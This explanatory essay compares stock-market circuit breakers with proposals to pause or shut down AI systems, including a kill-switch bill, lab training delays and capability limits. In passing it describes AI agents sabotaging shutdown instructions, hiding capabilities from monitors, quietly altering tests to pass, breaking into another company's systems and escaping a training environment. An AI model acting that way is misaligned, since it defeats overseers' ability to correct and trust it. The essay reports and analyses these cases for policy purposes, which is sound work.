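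Suppose an insurer programs its claims software to stop for an hour whenever payments exceed three times the normal rate. This would catch a fault that made the software pay every claim ten times over. It would also stop the software after a hailstorm, when thousands of customers file valid claims, because the trigger measures only the rate of payments. Staff would have an hour to find the cause. If they failed, the software would restart with any fault still in place. The insurer could require a manager's approval to restart, but then a hailstorm on a Friday night might hold up payments until Monday.

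American stock exchanges have faced the same choices since 1988, when they adopted circuit breakers after share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell about 9 per cent between 2:32 and 2:45 and then rebounded within minutes. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, explained the crash in a joint report that September. Investors were already nervous when a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that track the S&P 500 index of large companies. The seller used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' software bought the contracts and rapidly resold them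 to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the seller's program sold faster.

At about 2:45 the futures exchange's computers detected how quickly the price was falling and stopped trading in those contracts for five seconds. According to the regulators, selling pressure eased during the pause and more buyers came forward. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate anything, so the pause probably helped by interrupting programs that were reacting to one another. But one episode can't prove that prices would have kept falling without the pause.

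The pause did not cover shares, some of which fell much further than the futures. About 14 per cent of securities dropped at least 10 per cent below their 2:40 prices, and a few traded for one cent, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and several trading firms for the SEC.

Share trading had its own circuit breaker, but the first halt required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, and the Dow did not fall that far during the crash. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m. The people who wrote the rules had not planned for a crash that began late in the trading day and lasted minutes.

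FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee praised the five-second pause but warned that it might be too short if important news was driving prices down. Traders would need time to read the news and decide what shares were worth. Bart Chilton, a futures regulator, wanted more such pauses. In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, he called for "deep breath mechanisms" in markets where computers trade faster than people can follow.

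### Limits on US share trading

The exchanges changed their rules in 2012. The market-wide limits now depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

Single stocks have separate limits. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, explains that a share can trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For some large companies the band is 5 per cent either way, so a share that has averaged $100 can trade only between $95 and $105. Many other companies have wider bands. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

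The single-stock rule responds to how fast a price changes. Its band moves with the average price, so a slow decline over a whole day may never trigger it. The market-wide rule responds to the total fall since the day before, however gradual. One advantage of the single-stock rule is that a mistake in one company's shares doesn't stop trading in the rest.

Choosing the limits took decades of trial and error. The early ones were fixed numbers of points on the Dow, so they became tighter as the index rose. In January 1997 the exchanges set the first limit at 350 points, then about 5.4 per cent of the index. When the Dow first fell that far, on 27 October, 350 points was only 4.5 per cent. SEC staff later found that the Dow had fallen by that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945, and found little sign that the market was running out of buyers.

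Trading stopped for 30 minutes that afternoon and resumed at 3:06. Within 24 minutes, the Dow had lost another 200 points and hit the second limit, which closed the market for the day. The Working Group describes a common view that the second limit may have encouraged people to sell because it was so close to the first. The exchanges switched to percentage limits the next year.

The exchanges also changed the length of the trading halts several times. The first rules stopped trading for one or two hours. The exchanges halved these times in 1996 because their computers could match large numbers of orders more quickly, returned to longer halts in 1998, and set them at 15 minutes in 2012.

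### The four halts of March 2020

The S&P 500 reached the 7 per cent limit four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread:

| Date | Halt began | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Each time, trading stopped in more than 9,000 securities. Every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices fell further on all four days but never reached the 13 per cent limit.

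The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm. Its members ran the exchanges or traded on them, and its summary is more favourable than its evidence. According to the summary, price swings settled at levels similar to January's, but the detailed analysis supports this only for exchange-traded funds and similar products. Swings in ordinary shares settled at about the level of the other turbulent days that spring.

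Another study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices both increased just after trading resumed. But more people traded, and in particular more bought the shares that had fallen most. It seems the halts gave buyers time to gather but did not stop the decline.

In 2010 trading programs were reacting to one another, and interrupting them may have been enough. The pauses in 2020 could not have done much more than they did, because investors were reacting to a pandemic, which was still there 15 minutes later. The MIT Sloan business school quoted one of its finance professors, Hui Chen, asking whether the market needed to stop so often during such a fundamental shock.

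The halts also took effect at different times in different markets. Staff at the futures exchange halted trading manually after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays. Options exchanges cancelled roughly 5,000 trades that arrived after trading should have stopped.

Later that year the futures exchange changed how it restarts trading. Futures now resume after ten minutes, five minutes before shares, so that investors can see where prices are heading. Shares then reopen through auctions, which collect the waiting orders to find a price at which buyers and sellers can trade.

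Even bad trading days seldom reach the limits. *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) reports a sharp drop in November led by AI companies, but the fall was about half the size needed for a halt.

### Whether traders rush to beat a halt

A stock market circuit breaker could cause the panic it is meant to prevent. An investor who has borrowed money to buy shares can't sell them during a halt, however much the price might fall afterwards. As the price nears the level that triggers a halt, it becomes safer to sell early. If enough investors do this, they push the price to that level. Economists call this the magnet effect.

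*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market in which investors know the price at which trading will halt and plan for it. As the price nears that limit, it swings much more widely, trading surges, and large falls become more likely than large rises. The paper also reports similar patterns in market data. In an earlier version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) concluded that a circuit breaker makes the price more likely to reach the trigger.

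A simpler calculation shows why wider swings matter. If the price moves randomly with no trend, the chance that it touches the limit before the end of the day is

chance of a halt = 2 × Φ(−d ÷ s)

where d is the distance to the limit, s is the standard deviation of the price change over the rest of the day, and Φ is the normal distribution function found in statistical tables. Suppose the index is down 6 per cent, so that d is one percentage point. If s is also one point, the chance of a halt is about 32 per cent. If nervous trading doubles s to two points, the chance rises to about 62 per cent, though no new information has arrived.

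China's experience fits the theory. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that stopped trading after a 5 per cent fall. It stopped trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied both days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and found that the halts failed to stabilize the market.

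Evidence from March 2020 suggests otherwise. Researchers at the WFE, the international trade body for exchanges, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The Working Group also rejected the idea that the 7 and 13 per cent limits had a magnet effect, partly because prices kept falling after the 7 per cent halts and then settled at levels unrelated to either limit.

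The Working Group's argument is weak, because the magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt. Traders also had few chances to rush to trade ahead of the halts in March 2020. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second, and followed steep overnight falls in futures. Only the halt on 18 March followed a slide towards the limit over a couple of hours. The Working Group's better example is 11 March, when the index fell 6.07 per cent without reaching the limit.

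The results are probably mixed because the effect depends on the design. A 5 per cent limit is much easier to reach than a 7 per cent one, and investors have less reason to fear a 15-minute halt than the end of trading for the day. The Working Group had no data on the 20 per cent limit and drew no conclusion about it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests triggering halts by the size of price swings instead of by the price itself, which weakens the magnet effect in its model.

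People may join the rush to sell only because they fear others will act first. Red and Blue, the two countries in the earlier example, would race to re-alert their missiles for a similar reason. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares the rush to sell to a bank run, in which customers hurry to withdraw their money before the bank runs out.

Traders hurry to act before a pause begins, while Red and Blue would hurry to end one. Exchanges can largely prevent a race to restart by reopening trading in each share with an auction. No authority could stop Red's and Blue's crews at the same second or let them all resume together. Red would also lose its missiles if it lost the race, whereas a trader who sells too late loses money.

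A pause in AI services could lead to both kinds of race. Customers who heard that a shutdown was likely would submit as much work as they could beforehand, which might overload the system just as its operator was trying to slow it down. If several companies had to stop, each would want to restart first and take the others' customers. Giving notice would help customers prepare but worsen the early rush.

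### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency shutdowns. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into another company's systems during a security test.

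**Companies covered.** The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, measured at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

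The revenue test may exempt companies for their newest models, which are often their most capable. A model released in March has no revenue from the previous year, so if the test applies to each model separately, the company would be exempt for that model until at least the following January. The department could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do every year.

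**What triggers an order.** The department may act once it determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- an AI system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- an AI system hides a capability, intention or action from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down
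- an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

Examples of the last kind include changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorized access to the model's own weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Such an incident doesn't have to cause damage, so the government can act before anyone is hurt. But the definition is very broad, and might include a coding agent that quietly changed a test so that its program would pass.

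The bill doesn't count anything that happens during structured testing. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the OpenAI breach, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Lawyers could argue that the test was over once the agent reached another company's computers, but it would be harder to argue that OpenAI was already offering an unreleased model to customers.

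Any order the government gives must be proportionate to the incident. The mildest option is throttling, which slows an AI system or limits how much work it does without switching it off. The table shows how different measures might affect an insurer that uses a hosted model to settle 1,000 claims a day.

| Measure | Possible effect on the insurer |
|---|---|
| Throttle the model to half speed | It settles 500 claims a day |
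| Disable one capability, such as sending payments | The model assesses claims and staff pay them |
| Suspend one suspicious account | No effect, unless the account is the insurer's |
| Move customers to an earlier version | It settles most claims, perhaps with more errors |
| Shut the model down | It settles no claims with AI |

The bill would require every covered company to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. Lieu's announcement also lists throttling as a requirement, but the bill only tells the department to consider requiring it, along with switching customers to a backup. The bill doesn't define the difference between suspending a system and shutting it down. "Suspend" usually implies something temporary, but the bill sets no time limit for either.

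The secretary of homeland security decides whether to order an emergency shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. No judge has to approve the order first. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and must obey in the meantime. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

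A company could be fined up to $2 million for each day it broke the general rules and up to $20 million for each day it broke the emergency provisions. The larger fine would ruin a company that earned just enough from its model to be covered, about $1.4 million a day. A company that earned $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day, could afford it. The department could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court.

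The bill contains no exemption for models that government agencies use. An agency running a model on its own computers would not be a covered company, because it doesn't sell the service, but its supplier might be. An order to shut down a hosted model could therefore cut off a hospital and an intelligence agency at the same time, and the defense secretary has no formal say. The bill is unclear about whether an order would apply to copies on a customer's own network. The Pentagon would probably object to letting any supplier switch off models that the military has deployed.

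The bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security at the end of November. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before then. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

The bill creates a legal procedure rather than the switch its name suggests, and its trigger is much slower than a stock exchange's. The exchanges receive a new S&P 500 value every second, while an AI company would have up to 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. The department could find out sooner from the news or its own investigators, but somebody would still have to establish what had happened. The bill also doesn't specify what a company must prove before it can restart, or who would decide.

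### Objections to a shutdown order

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* raises the problem of business customers who need the service to continue. A shutdown would stop their work as well as whatever the government was worried about, and outages do more harm as organizations lose the staff who could do the work without AI. Customers might get no warning, since the AI company has to notify users only after receiving the order.

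Supporters can point to the bill's milder measures and to its instruction that the department consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. Mark Beall, head of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that customers will prefer AI they know someone can stop. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", he said in Lieu's announcement. Some customers probably would, but drivers control their own brakes, whereas the government would control this one. A bank would want to know how often the government might stop the AI it uses, and for how long.

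Moving customers to an earlier version would best answer the objection, if the company kept enough computers ready to run it. A company with backup capacity for 30 per cent of its normal traffic would have to choose which customers to serve. The earlier version might also share the fault, especially if the company trained both versions in similar ways.

Shutdown is also harder for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and run them. The government can order a company to stop its own service, but the company can't recall files that thousands of people have already downloaded. A developer that only publishes weights might not be covered at all, because the bill concerns hosted services and similar arrangements. Companies that host someone else's open-weight model could be covered, but only above the revenue limit. If ten unrelated companies each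 earned $60 million from the same model, they would earn $600 million in total and none would be covered.

The reply is that the law can be useful without reaching every copy. A large hosted service may have millions of users and can run many more agents at once than someone with a few computers. The bill also requires the department to consider how developers release their weights when it updates the definitions. The reply is convincing for faults that spread through one company's service, but weak for a model that has already copied itself elsewhere, which is one of the main reasons people want a kill switch. The bill counts access to a model's own weights as an incident, which might let the department act before a copy gets out, but 15 days is a long time to wait for a report.

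Foreign models would mostly keep running too. The bill isn't limited to American companies, so it might cover a foreign company that sold enough of its service. The department may investigate abroad where the law allows, but enforcing an order against a company with no American offices would be much harder. If an American model stopped and a foreign one didn't, customers might switch, some permanently.

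The strength of this objection depends on the reason for the shutdown. If a model is sabotaging its owner's systems, the owner is better off stopping it regardless of what foreign companies do. The objection is much stronger if the government wants to slow AI down in general, because foreign companies could use the time to get ahead. This bill allows orders only after an incident at a particular company, so it mainly covers the first situation.

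### Testing the pauses against the five conditions

Market halts meet the conditions for de-alerting much better than AI shutdowns do:

| Condition | Halt in share trading | AI shutdown under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Resting state | Yes, for short periods | Rarely |
| Countable units | Yes, listed securities on known exchanges | Large services, but not every copy |
| Known restoration time | 15 minutes, or the next trading day | None set |
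| Restoration that others can see | Yes, trading resumes in public | The department can inspect, but rivals cannot |
| A reserve | Barely needed for 15 minutes | A backup or earlier model, if there is one |

Shares still have value while trading is halted, and stock markets already close every night. A halt hurts investors who urgently need cash, but most investors can wait 15 minutes. Customers of an AI service need any pause to be very short, or a substitute to use during it.

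Exchanges also share binding rules. They know which securities exist and can halt trading in all of them together, although the delay in the futures market shows that even this takes work. The bill gives the department power over individual companies. It would let inspectors check whether a company had obeyed, but information that companies submit in confidence would be exempt from public disclosure. A foreign government would have little reason to believe that an American model was off, and little way to know when it was about to be turned back on.

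The restoration time and the reserve are the easiest conditions to improve, because a company can work on both alone. Industry-wide tests of the market circuit breakers take place four times a year, and every exchange must take part in at least two. The bill requires AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down but doesn't require them to practise. The department could add drills through its annual rules. In a drill, a company might move a tenth of its customers to an earlier model for an hour, then move them back. It would learn whether the backup could cope, which customers' work failed and how long a restart took, without stopping the whole service.

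## Slowing the release of new models

Slowing the release of new models, unlike a shutdown order, lets people keep using the models they already rely on. A hospital that plans its operations with this year's model can continue to do so, and misses only any improvements in the next one. The delay also gives testers more time to examine the new model and people who defend computer networks more time to prepare for it.

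The effect of a slowdown depends on which step the company delays. In pretraining, a new model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks and receives a reward for doing well. The company's own staff usually use the finished model before customers do, so if the company delays only the release, they may already be using it to build the next one. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI building better AI with less and less human help. OpenAI acknowledged in September that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Fortune (2026).

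### Staged release and government testing

In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a few users first and adds more later. Anthropic released Mythos this way, which let defenders of important software look for flaws before attackers had an equally good tool.

The company itself decides when to move to the next stage. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and improving AI. It sets two levels of ability. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one at the "Critical" level could open new routes. A model that reaches High must have safeguards before release. The framework sets no fixed waiting period, so the delay ends when OpenAI judges the safeguards good enough. This ties the delay to the danger, but OpenAI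 also loses sales by waiting.

Under an executive order of June 2026, companies can voluntarily let the US government test a new model for up to 30 days before release. Government testers usually check whether the model could help someone attack computer systems or make a biological weapon. The time limit applies whatever they find. If they discover something alarming, they can warn the company, but voluntary access doesn't by itself let them block the release. A month is long enough to run tests that are already prepared, but short for discovering a danger that nobody thought to test for.

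Neither method works well for open-weight models, because everyone gets the model as soon as the developer publishes the weights.

### Pausing alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that nine months later the company nonetheless delayed pretraining its next model, planned for November, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that make models more capable. The Claude models already on sale stayed available.

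Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic therefore decides both what counts as progress and when the delay ends.

The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). The wait restricts this internal use, which a release delay does not. It is short, but it gives staff some time to study a model before it helps build its successor.

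OpenAI says it also suspended training and testing of its strongest models in September because one of its agents had broken out of a closed training environment. The company said the suspension came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Around that time, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

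Companies will evidently accept a short delay that they control, but Anthropic's decision in February suggests they are much less willing to promise in advance to stop for an unknown length of time while others continue. Such a promise would matter most when a company had a powerful model nearly ready and a competitor close behind. A delay that the company can end at will gives little protection in that situation.

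### Agreed capability limits

If every leading lab accepted the same limit, none would fall behind by keeping to it. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed such limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would restrict how far AI may exceed human ability, and could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

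Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair as the proposal stands, because a limit that has no number and can rise is compatible with almost any speed. It would become a real restriction if someone other than the lab judged the safeguards.

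OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a few days earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives the correct word a 25 per cent chance every time has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely words. At 50 per cent, the perplexity is 2. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions, and models that predict better have generally also been better at reasoning and mathematics.

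Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. His best evidence came from OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, with capability scored on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

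| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, which hardly changes the loss. A lab at the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, which already worries alignment researchers. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the lab could also use the time to find better ways to train. Capability might then jump as soon as the limit rose.

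Each lab now measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so a shared limit would need a shared test. A lab might game that test by deliberately leaving similar text out of its training data so that its model does badly.

A perplexity limit would still slow progress somewhat. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight models with similar perplexity and found that their capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall. From this he estimated that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. He was unsure whether the result applies to the leading labs' closed models, particularly if a limit left them with no other way to improve.

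Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the labs would check the figures. These measures would be harder to cheat and would measure the danger more directly, but labs would have to agree on three thresholds instead of one. The headline on Faisal's article has Kaplan saying that OpenAI's speed limit "won't work", which is too strong, since he offered to collaborate on shared measures.

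### A legal pause

A law could take the decision about whether to wait away from the companies. Amodei favours a legally required version of Anthropic's waiting period, lasting 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). The period would start when a company finished a model, and the company could use the model for AI research when the period ended.

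The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Using a list of traits avoids Kaplan's objection to relying on one number, but what the bill bans then depends on how the list is worded. An article in the magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. If so, the bill would also take away services people already use, causing the same disruption as a shutdown order.

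A legal pause lasts until its terms or a new act of Congress end it, so a company can't end it by deciding that its safeguards are ready. This makes the pause more credible than Anthropic's six weeks, but harder to adjust if the law turns out to cover the wrong systems. Congress has not passed the bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for that Congress.

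### How much a delay changes

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It defines length by how long the task would take a skilled person. In November 2026 METR estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, so over a delay of t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t ÷ 3.6)

The best public models have a time horizon of about 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. The table shows how much that would grow during delays of different lengths if the trend continued.

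| Delay | Growth factor | Task length, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 | 30 hours |
| 30 days | 1.2 | 33 hours |
| Six weeks | 1.3 | 35 hours |
| 90 days | 1.8 | 48 hours |
| Six months | 3.2 | 86 hours |

The growth factor measures a different gap for each kind of delay. If the government tested every model for 30 days before release, the public would always be about a month behind the labs, but the labs' progress would not slow and the gap would stay at a factor of 1.2. If one company stopped all progress for six months while a competitor carried on, the competitor's models would improve by a factor of 3.2.

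The first company may lose its lead, depending on how far ahead it was. With a four-month lead, its models handle tasks about 2.2 times as long as a competitor's can. It is still ahead by a factor of about 1.5 after a two-month pause, but behind by the same factor after a six-month pause.

A wait before internal use recurs with every new model. If a company takes 120 days to build each generation and can't begin the next until the wait is over, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 12 per cent and a 90-day wait by 75 per cent. The 90-day wait would increase the doubling time from 3.6 months to 6.3. The real effect would be smaller, since staff could keep working with the previous model.

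METR's measure mainly covers software tasks with checkable answers. It doesn't show whether a model would help a terrorist, deceive its monitors or persuade voters. A 50% success rate is also much lower than a hospital or an army needs. A model that can do a 33-hour task may be no more dangerous than one that can do a 27-hour task, or it may be able to break into a system that stopped the earlier model. The measure also leaves out how many copies are running and what they cost, though a cheap model with a million users may matter more than a slightly better one with a hundred. The doubling time could also change. Pachocki expects that a burst of new training methods could come as early as 2027, partly from research done by AI.

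The arithmetic also leaves out what people do with the time. Thirty days may be worth a great deal if network defenders use them to repair the flaws a new model can find, while even six months would only postpone the danger if nobody did anything.

### The incentive to resume first

Companies or countries that had paused together might race to resume, somewhat as de-alerted rivals might race to restore their missiles. In the missile example, Blue's head start mattered little once Red's missiles were ready too. A lab that secretly resumed training would gain no chance to disarm its rivals, but its lead would last. If the others noticed after three months and restarted at once, the first lab would be ahead by a factor of about 1.8. It would keep that lead if everyone progressed at the same rate, and extend it if its better models sped up its research.

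Cheating on an AI pause is therefore less likely to cause panic within hours, but the cheater could expect a longer-lasting advantage. The other side would usually have time to respond by restarting its own training instead of attacking.

Other companies can see when a lab releases a model, but can't easily tell when it starts training one. During a pause, the lab's data centres would stay busy running existing models for customers, and many of the same chips can train new ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the difficulty is that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".

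Labs could publish more, but this could help their competitors. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying he hesitated to release OpenAI's perplexity figures because they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. He decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. Labs also have a reason to cheat when they publish their own figures. Kaplan's outside auditors would provide better evidence, and American companies could probably agree on them. The United States and China would find it much harder to admit each other's auditors. In June OpenAI called for an international organization that could help countries slow development together, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports, but no such body yet has the power to inspect a lab.

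A company that pauses new models has a kind of reserve in its existing models, which continue to work and earn money. This reserve makes a pause of a few weeks tolerable, but it protects the company less over six months, when customers could move to a competitor whose models handle tasks three times as long.

A country that fears military defeat can still rely on its nuclear-armed submarines at sea, which should deter even a rival with better AI. But AI might learn to find the submarines, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls a "transparent ocean". Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence designed them. If Fearon is right, a country can fall some months behind in AI without losing this deterrent. A government that doubts him will find any pause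 hard to accept, even if its submarines stay hidden.

### Whether delay concedes the lead

The usual argument against pausing is that it lets someone worse take the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument carefully before rejecting it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match the most competent people at every kind of mental work. If the first country to control AGI could dominate all the others, slowing down while a rival continues would be the worst possible choice.

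Supporters of racing also argue that delay does little to improve safety, because alignment researchers need advanced models to study and to help with their work. This argument is stronger against pausing training than against delaying release, since a lab can study a model it hasn't released.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither raced than if both did. They think this leaves out much of the danger. Racing could produce AI that nobody controls, give a tyrant AI that can be controlled, or provoke a war to stop the race, and the winner would suffer too. The middle column below gives their numbers for the racing view, though only the order of the numbers matters. The last column illustrates their objection by subtracting invented penalties of 2 from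 each side if one races and 3 if both do.

| Choices | Your payoff on the racing view | Your payoff after the added costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Only you race | 4 | 2 |
| Only your rival races | 0 | −2 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 |

With the added costs, each side does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is holding back or racing. If you think the chance that your rival will race is p, holding back is worth 3 − 5p on average and racing is worth 2 − 3p, so holding back is better whenever p is below 50 per cent. Other costs would give a different threshold. If the costs are small enough, racing is always better, so a person who thinks catastrophe very unlikely has no reason to be persuaded. For everyone else, the choice depends largely on whether they expect the rival to race, so a way to check that the rival is pausing would make them more willing to pause too.

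*Superintelligence Strategy* offers a different answer to the fear of losing the lead. Hendrycks and his co-authors say voluntary pauses by industry cannot change the race between states. They expect states to stop one another instead, by threatening to sabotage any project that might give its owner dominance, with methods ranging from secret cyberattacks on a training run to physical strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If the threat works, a country can slow down without conceding the lead, because its rival can't safely overtake it.

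A government that threatens sabotage needs much of the same information as one verifying a pause. It has to know what a rival is training, and how close the rival is to succeeding, to decide when to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want data centres to be more open to outside scrutiny, and far from cities. A government that believed time was running out might also attack too early because of a mistaken report, just as Red had a reason to bomb Blue's crews before their missiles were ready.

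Rendall and colleagues doubt that sabotage would be practical. Computer attacks might not do enough damage, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over work that looks harmless. They think a government might take that risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that carefully designed deterrent measures could help persuade rivals not to race, but they prefer cooperation because it carries less risk of war.

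The case for racing is weakest if the rival isn't racing. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear to be trying to reach superintelligence first, and warned that an American rush to get there could change that. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so their judgement isn't independent support for that paper. Chinese companies do release strong models, and a government could decide to race without announcing it. But if the judgement is correct, a six-month pause would set the United States back less than the factor of 3.2 suggests, because that figure is based on a rival already moving at full speed.
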